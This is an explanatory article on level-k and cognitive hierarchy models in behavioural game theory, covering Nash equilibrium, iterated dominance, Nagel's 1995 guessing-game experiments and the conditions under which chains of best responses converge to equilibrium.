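# Level-k reasoning in games, and when it approaches Nash equilibrium

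## Best responses, Nash equilibrium and players who think a few steps ahead

Level-k reasoning is a model of how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose. It comes from behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that compares the predictions of game theory with what people do in experiments and markets. The model assumes that players think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses without considering the others' reasoning, a level-1 player makes the best choice against level 0, a level-2 player makes the best choice against level 1, and so on. Economists proposed the model in the mid-1990s because people playing an unfamiliar game often depart in regular ways from Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction of game theory. Whether the choices of higher and higher levels approach the equilibrium can be studied mathematically, but the number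 of steps real people take has to be measured in experiments, and it can be small even in games where the higher levels do approach equilibrium.

### A small game and its equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of possible strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a full plan of play. If everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is either a single choice or a random draw among choices with fixed probabilities, called a mixed strategy.

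The table below shows the payoffs in a two-player game, with Row's payoff first in each cell and Column's second. Row picks Top, Middle or Bottom, Column picks Left or Right, and neither sees the other's pick. The game comes from *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (Liu and Ziegler, 2026). This version renames the choices and changes one of Row's payoffs from 2 to 3 to avoid a tie later on.

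| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 0 | −1, 1 |

A best response is the choice with the highest payoff for a player, given what the player expects the others to do. If Row expects Left, her best response is Middle, with a payoff of 2. If she expects Right, it is Top, with a payoff of 3. If she thinks Left and Right are equally likely, Top averages 1.5, Middle 1 and Bottom −1, so she picks Top.

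A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. This game has exactly one, in which Row plays Middle and Column plays Left. Middle is a best response to Left, and Left is a best response to Middle. In every other cell, at least one player would gain by switching. For example, if Row plays Top and Column plays Left, Row would gain by switching to Middle.

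There is another route to the same answer, and it matters later because it proceeds in steps. One choice strictly dominates another if it pays more whatever the others do. It weakly dominates the other if it never pays less and sometimes pays more. (The guessing game with which Rosemarie Nagel made the level-k model famous depends on weak dominance.) Top strictly dominates Bottom, since Row gets 0 or 3 from Top and −1 from Bottom. Column has no such easy decision at the outset, because Right is the better choice against Bottom and Left is the better choice against Top or Middle. The steps run as follows:

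1. Row will not play Bottom, so delete it.
2. With Bottom gone, Left pays Column 1 and Right pays him 0, whichever row is left. Delete Right.
3. With Right gone, Middle pays Row 2 and Top pays her 0. Delete Top.

Middle and Left remain. A game in which repeated deletion leaves one choice per player is dominance-solvable. Each round of deletion requires stronger assumptions than the last. Deleting Bottom requires only that Row is rational, meaning that she best-responds to some belief. Deleting Right requires that Column is rational and believes that Row is rational. Deleting Top requires that Row is rational and believes both that Column is rational and that Column believes Row is rational.

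Theorists use k-rationalizability to measure how long a choice survives this process. A choice is 1-rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other player, 2-rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief that the other makes a 1-rationalizable choice, and so on. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri explain in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (2012) that in a two-person game the k-rationalizable choices are exactly those that survive k rounds of strict deletion. Top is therefore 2-rationalizable here but not 3-rationalizable.

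### What equilibrium asks of players

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) splits equilibrium into two requirements. Players must be rational, meaning that they best-respond to their beliefs, and mutually consistent, meaning that their beliefs match what the others actually do. Players can easily meet the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose Row expects Right and plays Top, while Column expects Top and plays Left. Both best-respond to their beliefs, but Row's belief is wrong, so she earns 0 and the outcome is not an equilibrium.

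Experience is the most plausible source of correct beliefs about other players. Crawford and his colleagues point out that players who have met enough similar games tend to learn their way to equilibrium. A player meeting a game for the first time has to reason their way there, either by carrying the deletion of dominated choices through to the end or by looking for a pair of choices that support each other. The experiments in Crawford and colleagues' survey suggest that people tend to avoid both kinds of reasoning. The level-k model mainly describes these first responses. It assumes that players best-respond to their beliefs about each other, but not that those beliefs are correct.

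### The level-k model

The model was first stated in Stahl and Wilson's *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994) and Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Stahl and Wilson followed their paper with *On Players′ Models of Other Players* (1995). Nagel described players as "strategic of degree" n, and "level-k" became the usual name only later.

Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, give a precise definition for games with two players and finitely many choices. It begins with an anchor, a probability distribution over choices for each player, which describes level 0. The theory does not explain the anchor; the analyst supplies it. The higher levels follow:

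- A level-1 choice is a best response to the other player's anchor.
- For every k above 1, a level-k choice is a best response to a belief that the other player makes a level-(k−1) choice.

If two choices tie as best responses, both count as level-k choices under this definition, though many applied papers add a tie-breaking rule. Without ties, each level has one choice, and the choices at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on form a best-response chain.

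Most applications assume that level 0 chooses at random, with every option equally likely. In the game above, a level-1 Row therefore expects Left and Right with equal probability and plays Top, for an average payoff of 1.5. A level-1 Column expects each row with probability one third. He plays Left because it gives him 1 against two of the three rows, while Right gives him 1 against only one. A level-2 Row expects Left and plays Middle, and a level-2 Column expects Top and plays Left. Players at every higher level make the same choices as at level 2.

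Level-0 players need not choose at random, and the chain of best responses depends on what they do. Suppose instead that a level-0 Row plays Bottom and a level-0 Column plays Right. The next table compares the two chains.

| Level | Row (random level 0) | Column (random level 0) | Row (level 0 plays Bottom) | Column (level 0 plays Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any row, equal chances | either column, equal chances | Bottom | Right |
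| 1 | Top | Left | Top | Right |
| 2 | Middle | Left | Top | Left |
| 3 | Middle | Left | Middle | Left |

Row now needs three steps to reach Middle instead of two. She never needs more than three, whatever the anchor. Crawford and his co-authors note that a level-k choice in a two-person game always survives k rounds of strict deletion, and only Middle and Left survive three rounds here. There is no such guarantee in games that deletion does not solve, and in some of them the chain never settles.

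Players can make mistakes that sharply reduce their payoffs before their play reaches equilibrium. With the random anchor, a level-1 Row plays Top because she expects 1.5 on average, but a level-1 Column plays Left and she gets nothing. A level-2 Row does well against a level-2 Column because she correctly expects Left. She is still wrong about his reasoning, since she takes him for a level-1 player who treats her moves as random, when he has worked out that she might play Top.

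### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-5 player in the model above believes that everyone else is at level 4, which is a strange thing to believe about a crowd. Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed a variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Let f(h) be the true share of level-h players in the population. A level-k player believes that the share of level-h players among the others is

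gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)) for every h below k,

and zero for level k and above. Players thus have the relative sizes of the lower groups right, and overlook anyone who thinks as far as they do or further. Camerer and colleagues defend this blind spot with evidence that people overrate their own relative skill in many domains.

For the shares themselves they use the Poisson distribution,

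f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ, written tau in words, is the average number of thinking steps. The formula makes the ratio f(k)/f(k−1) equal to τ/k, so each further step of thinking is harder to find in the population relative to the step before it. The authors reason that every step adds to the load on a player's working memory. They report that an average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games. With tau at 1.5, about 22 percent of players are at level 0, 33 percent at level 1, 25 percent at level 2, 13 percent at level 3 and 7 percent above that.

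Level 1 players behave the same way in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, since only level 0 is below them, but the models can differ from level 2 up. With tau at 1.5, a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. In the level-k model, she is certain that all of them are at level 1.

In the small game with a random level 0, this changes nothing. Row at level 2 puts the chance of Left at 80 percent (all of the level-1 players and half of the level-0 players), which makes Middle worth 1.6 and Top worth 0.6, so she plays Middle in either model. With the Bottom and Right anchor, the two models predict different choices at level 3. Row then thinks that 28 percent of Columns are at level 0, 41 percent at level 1 and 31 percent at level 2. The level-0 and level-1 players choose Right, and the level-2 players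 choose Left. Top is worth about 2.07 to her and Middle about 0.62, so she plays Top, even though the third round of deletion removed it. Top is the better choice if the population is as she believes. This illustrates a general point in Crawford and his co-authors' survey, that a level-k player in the cognitive hierarchy model may make a choice that is not k-rationalizable. This never happens in the ordinary level-k model of a two-person game.

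### What a level is

The ordinary level-k model does not need any real level-0 players, who choose without thinking. Crawford and his co-authors stress that level 0 may exist only in a level-1 player's beliefs about the others, and in a level-2 player's beliefs about those beliefs. Their survey finds that estimates of the real share of level-0 players are usually zero or close to it. The cognitive hierarchy model, by contrast, always gives level 0 a positive share because of its Poisson formula. Some experiments do find level-0 players. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had students send a teammate a written argument for their choice in a guessing game, and on that evidence classed eleven of 72 as level 0. The chain of best responses depends only on what others expect level-0 players to do,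 not on what such players actually do.

The higher levels also need care, because a level is first a label for a choice and may not reflect how the player reasoned. In the prisoner's dilemma in Camerer (1997), *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so every level from 1 upward defects, and an observer can't tell from a defection how far the player thought. The same problem arises when two people play many rounds. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, point out that one person may plan to defect in every round because she thinks her opponent picks a plan at random, which makes her level 1. Another may make the same plan because she expects constant defection, which makes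 her level 2. A third may make it because she is confused or copying someone. Gill and Rosokha therefore use data on what players expected of their opponents as well as on what they chose.

Correctly identifying a person's level does not explain why she stopped there. She may have reached the limit of her ability, or she may be able to go further but expect the others to stop early. Liu and Ziegler's 2025 paper treats k as only an index, separate from how deeply a player can reason. Crawford and his co-authors lean towards beliefs as the main reason people stop, though they grant that the evidence is not conclusive. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, also read recent experiments as showing that beliefs often drive level-k behaviour. If so, a person's level should depend on whom she thinks she is playing. Levels also do not seem to be stable across games. Georganas,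 Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between them.

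## Nagel's guessing game of 1995

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing what the others pick. The winner is the player whose number is closest to p times the average of all the numbers, where p is a multiplier everyone knows beforehand. If p is two thirds and the average is 60, the target is 40. Players who tie split the prize. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each level of reasoning leads to a different guess, so an experimenter can estimate a player's level from the guess.

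### From a newspaper contest to the laboratory

The game's other name, the p-beauty contest, goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the one whose picks best match the average preference of all the entrants. Picking one's own favourites is a poor strategy, and so is picking the faces most people like best, because the other entrants are also trying to predict the crowd. Keynes supposed that some people practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees" of this reasoning (quoted in Bühren and Frank, 2009, *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*).

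Keynes's contest corresponds to a guessing game with p equal to 1, which cannot be used to measure depth of reasoning. As Nagel pointed out, a player who starts from 50 picks 50 no matter how many steps they reason. Any number is an equilibrium as long as everyone picks it. When p is not 1, further steps of reasoning change the guess.

Alain Ledoux, the chief editor of the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*, ran such a game in 1981. His magazine had held a puzzle competition with almost 15,000 entrants, and 4,078 of them tied for first place. Ledoux sent them new puzzles and, to avoid another tie, ended by asking for a whole number between 1 and 1 billion. The entrant closest to two thirds of the average would win. The average was about 134.8 million, so the target was about 89.9 million, or 9 percent of the maximum. In a blog post, *Nagel's guessing/beauty contest game* (2009), the economist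 Alvin Roth repeats these figures from a historical note by Bühren and Frank. They point out that the target in a first round is usually much higher, and explain the low one by the selection of the players, who had all solved a round of puzzles and knew that the others had too.

Economists did not know about Ledoux's tiebreaker until he happened to enter an online guessing game that Bühren and Frank ran for more than 6,000 chess players. In *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* (2012), Bühren, Frank and Nagel call him the "forgotten inventor" of the game.

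The French game theorist Hervé Moulin used the game in a 1986 textbook to explain rationalizability, and Nagel, Bühren and Frank (2017), in *Inspired and inspiring*, describe him as central to its discovery. Nagel learned of the game from Roger Guesnerie, who had a game theory class play it as a demonstration. She wrote her doctorate at Bonn under Reinhard Selten between 1989 and 1994, then worked with Roth in Pittsburgh. Roth reports that she decided to run a careful experiment after noticing her own thoughts while playing.

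### Why 0 is the only equilibrium

When p is two thirds, the target can't exceed 66.7 because the average can't exceed 100. A player is therefore always closer to the target with 66.7 than with 90. Switching from 90 to 66.7 never hurts her and sometimes lets her win where 90 would have lost, so 66.7 weakly dominates 90. The same is true of every other number above 66.7. The dominance is only weak because another player may be closer than either number, in which case both choices earn nothing.

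Suppose a player is confident that nobody will pick a number above 66.7. Then the target can't exceed 44.4, and she can delete everything above that. If she is also confident that the others will delete those numbers, the limit drops to 29.6, and so on. After n rounds of deletion, the highest remaining number is 100pⁿ, where p is 2/3 in this example. This limit stays above 0 after any finite number of rounds, but it eventually falls below any given positive number, so only 0 survives every round.

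Nagel also gives a shorter proof that doesn't involve deletion. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which k, the highest number anyone picked with positive probability, was above 0. The target would be below k, since it is a fraction of an average that can't exceed k. A player who picked k could then improve her chances by picking a smaller number, so this would not be an equilibrium. But if everyone picks 0, nobody gains by switching. In a group of 15, a single player who switches to 30 raises the target to only 1.3, and the players at 0 win.

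This result depends on letting players choose fractions. If 15 players may pick only whole numbers and p is two thirds, then everyone picking 1 is also an equilibrium. A player who drops to 0 lowers the target from 0.67 to 0.62, which is still closer to 1 than to 0. *On p-Beauty Contest Integer Games* (López, 2001) shows that the number of equilibria in the whole-number game depends on p and the number of players, and that deleting weakly dominated choices may leave more than one outcome.

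### Counting steps from 50

Nagel doubted that people work their way down from 100. In her model, a level-0 player picks 50, either because it is the average of numbers picked at random or because it stands out. Level 1 then picks 50 times p and level 2 picks 50 times p squared. In general, a level-n player, who is n steps from 50, picks

50 × pⁿ.

For p equal to two thirds, the chain is 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, and so on. The table continues this chain and gives the chains for the other two multipliers in Nagel's experiment, along with the limits that deletion produces.

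| Step n | Choice if p = 1/2 | Choice if p = 2/3 | Choice if p = 4/3 | Highest number left after n rounds of deletion, p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 88.9 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 14.8 | 100 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 100 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 100 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 100 | 1.7 |

The choices fall below 1 at step 10 when p is two thirds, and at step 6 when p is one half. For any p below 1, they approach 0 as n grows but never reach it. When p is four thirds, the formula gives 118.5 at step 3, so players at that step and above pick 100, the highest number allowed.

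A player who starts at 100 and works down eliminates numbers that make no sense to choose. Two rounds of this rule out everything above 44.4, but she needs some further idea to settle on a number. A player who starts at 50 guesses what the others will do and responds to that guess, which gives her a specific number.

When p is one half, it is hard to tell whether people start at 100 or at 50, because deletion gives the limits 50, 25 and 12.5, and Nagel's chain reaches the same numbers one step earlier. She therefore also used two thirds. With two thirds, choices would bunch at 66.7 and 44.4 if people started at 100 and picked the highest number left, and at 33.3 and 22.2 if they started at 50. She added four thirds because no choice is dominated in that version, so deletion predicts nothing. Everyone picking 0 and everyone picking 100 are both equilibria when p is four thirds, and the chain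 from 50 leads to 100.

### First-round choices

Nagel ran ten sessions, three with p = 1/2, four with p = 2/3 and three with p = 4/3. Each had 15 to 18 participants, who sat far apart in a large classroom and played four rounds with the same group. Nobody took part in more than one session. Participants wrote their numbers on cards and could explain them on a separate sheet. After each round the experimenter wrote all the numbers on the blackboard without names, along with the average and the target. The winner of each round got 20 Deutschmarks (about 13 dollars at the time), and everyone got 5 Deutschmarks for turning up.

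| p | Players | Average, round 1 | Median, round 1 | p times the average | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 27.05 | 17 | 13.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2/3 | 67 | 36.73 | 33 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 60.12 | 66 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 88.9 |

Nobody picked 0 in the first round of the seven sessions with p below 1, and only 6 percent picked a number below 10. Few people picked dominated numbers. With p at two thirds, 10 percent went above 67, and with p at one half, 6 percent went above 50. People picked higher numbers when the multiplier was higher, and the differences between the three groups were far too large to be due to chance, so the participants were responding to the rules rather than picking at random.

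To check whether the choices bunched around the steps, Nagel drew an interval around each step. With p at two thirds, step 1 covered 30 to 37, step 2 covered 20 to 25 and step 3 covered 13 to 16. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps between the intervals were about as wide as the intervals. The intervals contained significantly more choices than they would have if participants had spread their choices evenly between step 0 and step 3. The difference was significant at the 1 percent level for two of the multipliers and at the 5 percent level for the third. With p at one half or two thirds, almost half of all choices were near step 1 or step 2. In all three groups, only 6 to 10 percent were at step 3 or beyond.

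When Nagel repeated the exercise with 100 as the starting point, the steps did not match the bunches in the sessions with p at two thirds. With p at four thirds, every step from 100 stays at 100, so the steps can't explain any bunches below it. She concluded that most people had not started at 100. The participants' written explanations also seemed to fit her model. However, more than half the players in the sessions with p below 1 picked numbers that were not close to either of the two main steps.

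Choices near step 2 came closest to winning when p was below 1. With p at one half, the target for the pooled data was 13.5, and nearly 30 percent of the choices were in the step-2 interval around it, more than in any other interval. With p at two thirds, about a quarter of the players picked numbers near step 2, which was close to the target of 24.5. A player who picked the equilibrium number, 0, would have been as far from that target as one who picked 49. With p at four thirds, the average across sessions gives a target of about 80, between step 1 and step 2.

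### What happened in later rounds

When p was below 1, the numbers players chose fell in every session. In the three sessions with p at one half, the median started between 14 and 30 and was at or below 2 by the fourth round, but only three of the 48 players picked exactly 0 in that round. In the four sessions with p at two thirds, the median started between 28 and 35 and ended between 3 and 10. The averages fell less regularly than the medians because a few high numbers can raise an average. In one session the average rose from 3.8 to 13.0 between the third and fourth rounds while the median fell below 1.

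Nagel compared this process to "unraveling" in some labour markets, a term she used in her paper's title. Employers in these markets try to hire a little earlier than their competitors, who respond by hiring earlier still.

In one of Nagel's sessions with p at two thirds, the median choice fell from 35 in round 1 to 3 in the last round, although the players hardly reasoned more deeply. To measure their depth of reasoning from round 2 on, Nagel assumed that each player started from the previous round's average, which was on the blackboard, and took some number of steps from there. The average in round 1 was 37.7, so a player taking two steps would pick 37.7 × 4/9, or 16.8, in round 2. The actual median was 17. The average in round 2 was 20.2, so two steps led to 9.0 in round 3, and the median was 9. In the last round, two steps led to 4.4, and the median was 3.

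In all the sessions with p below 1, the most common depth stayed at about two steps. With p at two thirds, 31 percent of players were at that depth in round 2, 46 percent in round 3 and 48 percent in round 4. Nagel therefore rejected the idea that depth increases with experience. The evidence from the last round is less clear than her conclusion suggests. The share of players at step 3 or beyond rose from 19 percent in round 3 to 33 percent in round 4 with p at two thirds, and from 17 to 44 percent with p at one half. In three of the seven sessions, step 3 was at least as common as any other step in the last round. After the first round, choices no longer bunched around the steps, so the classification by steps mostly measures how far below the previous round's average people chose.

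Within a single round, higher-level players pick lower numbers because they expect more reasoning from the others. Over several rounds, however, the group can get close to 0 without anyone moving up a level. If p were two thirds and every player always took two steps from the last average, the average would fall to four ninths of its previous value each round. After three more rounds it would be less than a tenth of where it started. A falling average is therefore not in itself evidence that people are reasoning towards equilibrium, and a group can approach equilibrium even if its members stop at two steps.

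Nagel's own explanation is that players correct their last mistake. She defined a player's adjustment factor as the player's number divided by the previous average (or by 50 in round 1). The best factor, in hindsight, is the one that would have hit the target. In round 2 of the session above, the target was two thirds of 20.2, or 13.5, and the round 1 average was 37.7, so the best factor was 13.5/37.7, or 0.36. A player who picked 25 in round 2 had a factor of 0.66, which was too high, so the theory predicts a lower one in round 3. A player who picked 8 had a factor of 0.21, which was too low, and is likely to use a higher one. That player may still pick a smaller number, because the average fell from 37.7 to 20.2.

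Among players who had not just won anything, 73 percent of the changes went in the predicted direction, with between 67 and 78 percent doing so in each session. A simpler theory, that people lower their factor every time, was right in 58 percent of cases. The learning theory predicts only the direction of the change, which is a modest test. Some of its success may not come from learning, since a player who picks an unusually high factor by chance will probably pick a lower one next time anyway.

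Learning was easier when p was four thirds than when it was below 1. With p at four thirds, once the average goes above 75, the target is above 100, so 100 is the best number to pick and remains so. In round 3, 59 percent of players picked it, and in round 4, 68 percent did. Some of the others wrote that they were trying to bring the average down, or that their share of a split prize would be too small to make choosing 100 worthwhile. With p below 1, the best number falls whenever the players' choices fall, and 0 was not the best choice in any round.

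### Are the steps really best responses?

The model treats 50 times p as the best response to players who pick 50 on average, and strictly speaking it is not. One reason is that each player's own number is part of the average. If there are M players and the others average m, a player who picks x makes the overall average ((M − 1)m + x)/M. She hits the target exactly if x is p times that average, which gives

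x = p(M − 1)m / (M − p).

With p at two thirds and the others choosing 50, a player who allows for the effect of their own number on the average would choose 32.6 in a group of 15, rather than 33.3. A second step gives 21.2 rather than 22.2. Nagel includes this correction in a footnote and says that there was no sign of participants trying to compute it. It makes little difference to her results, because both corrected numbers fall inside the intervals she drew around steps 1 and 2. The correction is much larger in small groups. With three players, for example, step 1 is 28.6.

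The prize causes more trouble than the average does. A player doesn't need to hit the target to win, only to be closer to it than anyone else. Suppose that 14 others all pick 50 and she picks 20. The average is 48 and the target is 32, so she is 12 away, the others are 18 away, and she takes the whole prize. If she picks 49 she also wins, because the target is then about 33 and she is slightly closer to it than the others. If she picks 10, the target is 31.6, and she loses because she is 21.6 away and they are only 18.4 away. With p at two thirds, every number below 50 and above

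50(M − 4) / (3M − 4)

wins outright. In a group of 15, that means every number between 13.4 and 50. With p at one half, every number below 50 wins, including 0.

A player wins the same 20 marks with any of these numbers, so all of them are best responses and, under a definition that counts ties, level-1 choices. A player who picks 22 may be at level 2, as Nagel assumed, or at level 1. The range of best responses also makes the later steps of the chain arbitrary. In a group of 15, the sequence 50, 14, 4, 1.1, 0.3 is a best-response chain and gets below 1 in four steps. So is 50, 49, 48, 47, in which a level-20 player picks 30. Some chains never approach the equilibrium. In the sequence 50, 45, 42.5, 41.25, each player halves the distance to 40 and wins the whole prize against opponents who are all one step behind, but no player at any level goes below 40.

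Part of the problem goes away if level-0 players really choose at random, because a player who doesn't know what the others will pick can't rely on choosing a number just below theirs. Aiming for the expected target is then close to the best choice. With three players and p at two thirds, if two of them pick at random between 0 and 100, the third wins 67.2 percent of the time by picking 33.3. She wins 71.0 percent of the time with 28.6, the expected target after correcting for the effect of her own pick on the average, and 71.6 percent with 25.8, her best number. The problem returns at level 2, because a level-2 player is certain that both opponents will pick 25.8, and in a game of three any lower number then wins.

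Breitmoser makes this criticism in general terms in *Strategic reasoning in p-beauty contests* (2012). He shows that guessing the expected target is not generally a best response, even with more than two players, and that strict best responses do not lead to a chain close to 50pⁿ. His earlier working paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning versus Iterated Reasoning in p-Beauty Contest Guessing Games* (2010), reaches the same conclusion after allowing for the player's own weight in the average. It also finds that the chain is still not unique after the standard refinements, which rule out choices that look good only if the others never make a mistake.

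Breitmoser then asked whether other models fit the data better. One is quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but make them less often the more they lower the player's payoff, and correctly allow for the mistakes of others. A player in such an equilibrium doesn't pick 0, because she knows that the others will not all pick it. Another is noisy introspection, in which players think through a series of responses to responses and become less certain with each step. In six data sets, a mixture of these two models described the choices better than a mixture of levels did. If he is right, many people who look like level-2 players may be reasoning in a way closer to equilibrium, with an allowance for error.

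Nagel's model can survive the first part of this criticism if it describes a rule of thumb rather than exact best responses. She called step 1 a "naive best reply" from the start, and *The economic engineer comes to the Keynesian Beauty Contest*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, quotes her much later explaining the levels with the same simple multiplication. People who multiply 50 by two thirds once or twice produce bunches at 33 and 22 whether or not those numbers are optimal. But the rule is then an assumption about how people calculate, so the claim that level-k players differ from equilibrium players only in their beliefs is no longer exactly true of this game. This defence also does not answer the statistical comparison of how well the models fit the whole spread of choices.

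If each player loses the square of her distance from the target, instead of competing for a prize for being closest, she has only one best response, which is the formula above with m as the average she expects from the others. For p below 1, each step of reasoning then multiplies the previous choice by p(M − 1)/(M − p), which is slightly less than p, so the choices fall to 0 a little faster than in Nagel's chain.

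## When higher levels lead to equilibrium, and when they do not

The chain of best responses converges to 0 in a guessing game with a squared penalty, but in other games a chain can reach equilibrium in one step, cycle, or move away from an equilibrium it started near. A few results with short proofs explain which of these happens.

### Where a chain can come to rest

Suppose that payoffs are continuous, which means that a small change in anyone's choice changes payoffs only a little. Suppose also that the choices at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on get closer and closer to some limit. That limit must be a Nash equilibrium:

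1. At each level k, a player's choice pays her at least as much as any alternative would if the others choose as level-(k−1) players do.
2. As k rises, the choices at level k and at level k−1 both approach the limit.
3. Because payoffs are continuous, the comparison in step 1 still holds at the limit. If the others play their part of the limit, no alternative pays a player more than her own part does, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

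Whether higher levels lead to equilibrium therefore depends on whether the chain has a limit. With finitely many choices, the chain has a limit only if it eventually stops changing.

If payoffs are not continuous, the limit of a best-response chain need not be an equilibrium. In Nagel's game with p at two thirds, for example, one chain approaches 40, but everyone picking 40 is not an equilibrium because a player who drops to 39 gets the whole prize instead of a share.

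A game can also have an equilibrium that no level reaches. Take rock-paper-scissors, with 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and add a fourth choice, a flag. Two players who both show a flag get 1 each, and if only one does, both get 0. Both showing a flag is an equilibrium, since a player who switches gets 0. But if level 0 plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, level 3 plays rock again, and no level shows a flag. Camerer and colleagues found the same problem when they fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to thirteen of Stahl and Wilson's games. In three of them, no number of thinking steps leads to the equilibrium strategy, yet players often chose it. The best-fitting tau was 0, which means that everyone picks at random.

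### Best responses that shrink distances

In many games a player needs to predict only one number, such as the others' average choice. Let B(x) be the best response of a player who expects x, and suppose everyone has the same rule B. Suppose also that B shrinks distances, meaning that for some q below 1, the responses to any two expectations are at most q times as far apart as the expectations. Then there is exactly one equilibrium in which everyone makes the same choice, and the chain of level-k choices converges to it from any starting point.

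- There can't be two such equilibria. If x and y were both equilibria, then B(x) = x and B(y) = y, so the distance between x and y would be at most q times itself. Only a distance of 0 satisfies that.
- The chain has a limit. The move from level 1 to level 2 is at most q times as long as the move from level 0 to level 1, the next is at most q² times as long, and so on. After level k, all the remaining moves together are at most qᵏ/(1 − q) times as long as the first one, which shrinks to nothing. The limit x* satisfies B(x*) = x*, so it is an equilibrium.
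- The chain approaches the limit at a geometric rate. Since x* is the best response to itself, each level is at most q times as far from x* as the level before. At level k, the distance is at most qᵏ times the starting distance.

The simplest case is a linear rule, B(x) = c + bx. The equilibrium solves x* = c + bx*, so x* = c/(1 − b) as long as b is not 1. Subtracting this equation from xₖ = c + bxₖ₋₁ gives xₖ − x* = b(xₖ₋₁ − x*), and therefore

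xₖ − x* = bᵏ(x₀ − x*).

Whether higher levels approach equilibrium depends on b. In the guessing game with a squared penalty, c is 0 and b is p(M − 1)/(M − p), which is roughly p in a large group. The table shows five rules, each with its equilibrium at 40 and level 0 at 50.

| b | c | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 45 | 42.5 | 41.25 | 40.6 | approaches from one side |
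| −0.5 | 60 | 35 | 42.5 | 38.75 | 40.6 | approaches, alternating sides |
| −1 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 | swings without end |
| 1.5 | −20 | 55 | 62.5 | 73.75 | 90.6 | moves away on one side |
| −1.5 | 100 | 25 | 62.5 | 6.25 | 90.6 | moves away, alternating sides |

If b is exactly 1 and c is 0, as in Keynes's contest, every number is an equilibrium and the choice is the same at every level. With any other c, there is no equilibrium, and choices move by c at each level.

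If choices must lie between 0 and 100, the chains that move away from the equilibrium at 40 eventually reach those limits. With b at 1.5, this creates two more equilibria, at 0 and 100. A chain that starts above 40 ends at 100, and one that starts below 40 ends at 0. With b at −1.5, the chain ends up alternating between 0 and 100, and neither is an equilibrium.

A negative b is typical of markets in which firms decide how much to produce, as in Augustin Cournot's 1838 model. Suppose that the price is 120 minus total output and that production costs nothing. A firm's best output is then 60 minus half of what the others produce together. With two firms, the rule is 60 − 0.5x, as in the second row of the table, and the chain converges to 40 each. With three firms, the others produce twice their average, so b is −1. If level 0 produces 20, level 1 produces 40, level 2 produces 20, and so on,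 without ever reaching the equilibrium of 30. With four firms, b is −1.5, and the chain moves away from the equilibrium of 24 until it alternates between 0 and 60.

Even when a chain converges, its speed matters if real players take only a few steps, because level-2 players can be almost at equilibrium in one game and far from it in another. Shrinking the distance to equilibrium below 1 percent of its starting value takes 7 levels if b is 0.5, 12 if b is two thirds, and 44 if b is 0.9. A level-2 player has covered 75, 56 and 19 percent of the distance in these three cases.

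A chain of levels can also converge when the best response does not shrink distances. Suppose the best response is continuous and a higher expected choice never leads to a lower response. Then a chain that goes up at the first step never goes down later, and if choices have an upper limit, it converges to an equilibrium. A chain that starts by going down likewise converges if choices have a lower limit. If there are several equilibria, the starting point determines which one the chain reaches.

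### Games that repeated deletion solves

Some games lead every player to equilibrium after a fixed number of steps, whatever level 0 does. If m rounds of deleting strictly dominated choices leave one choice for each player in a two-player game, everyone at level m or above makes that choice. The proof relies on the fact that Crawford and colleagues describe, that a level-k choice survives k rounds of deletion:

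1. A level-1 choice is a best response to some belief. A strictly dominated choice is never a best response to any belief, so the level-1 choice survives the first round.
2. Suppose that every level-(k−1) choice survives k−1 rounds. A level-k player then expects only choices that survive k−1 rounds. Any choice that one of the first k rounds deletes pays less than some alternative against all the choices she expects. It can't be her best response, so her choice survives k rounds.
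3. Step 2 applies to every level in turn. Only the equilibrium choice survives m rounds, so level m and all higher levels choose it.

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020), in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*, illustrate this with an undercutting game. Two players each name a whole number from 1 up to some maximum, say 100. A player earns 1 if her number is exactly one below the other's or if both name 1, and nothing otherwise. Naming 100 never earns anything, so a random draw from the lower numbers strictly dominates it. Once 100 is eliminated, 99 never earns anything either, and so on until only 1 is left after 99 rounds.

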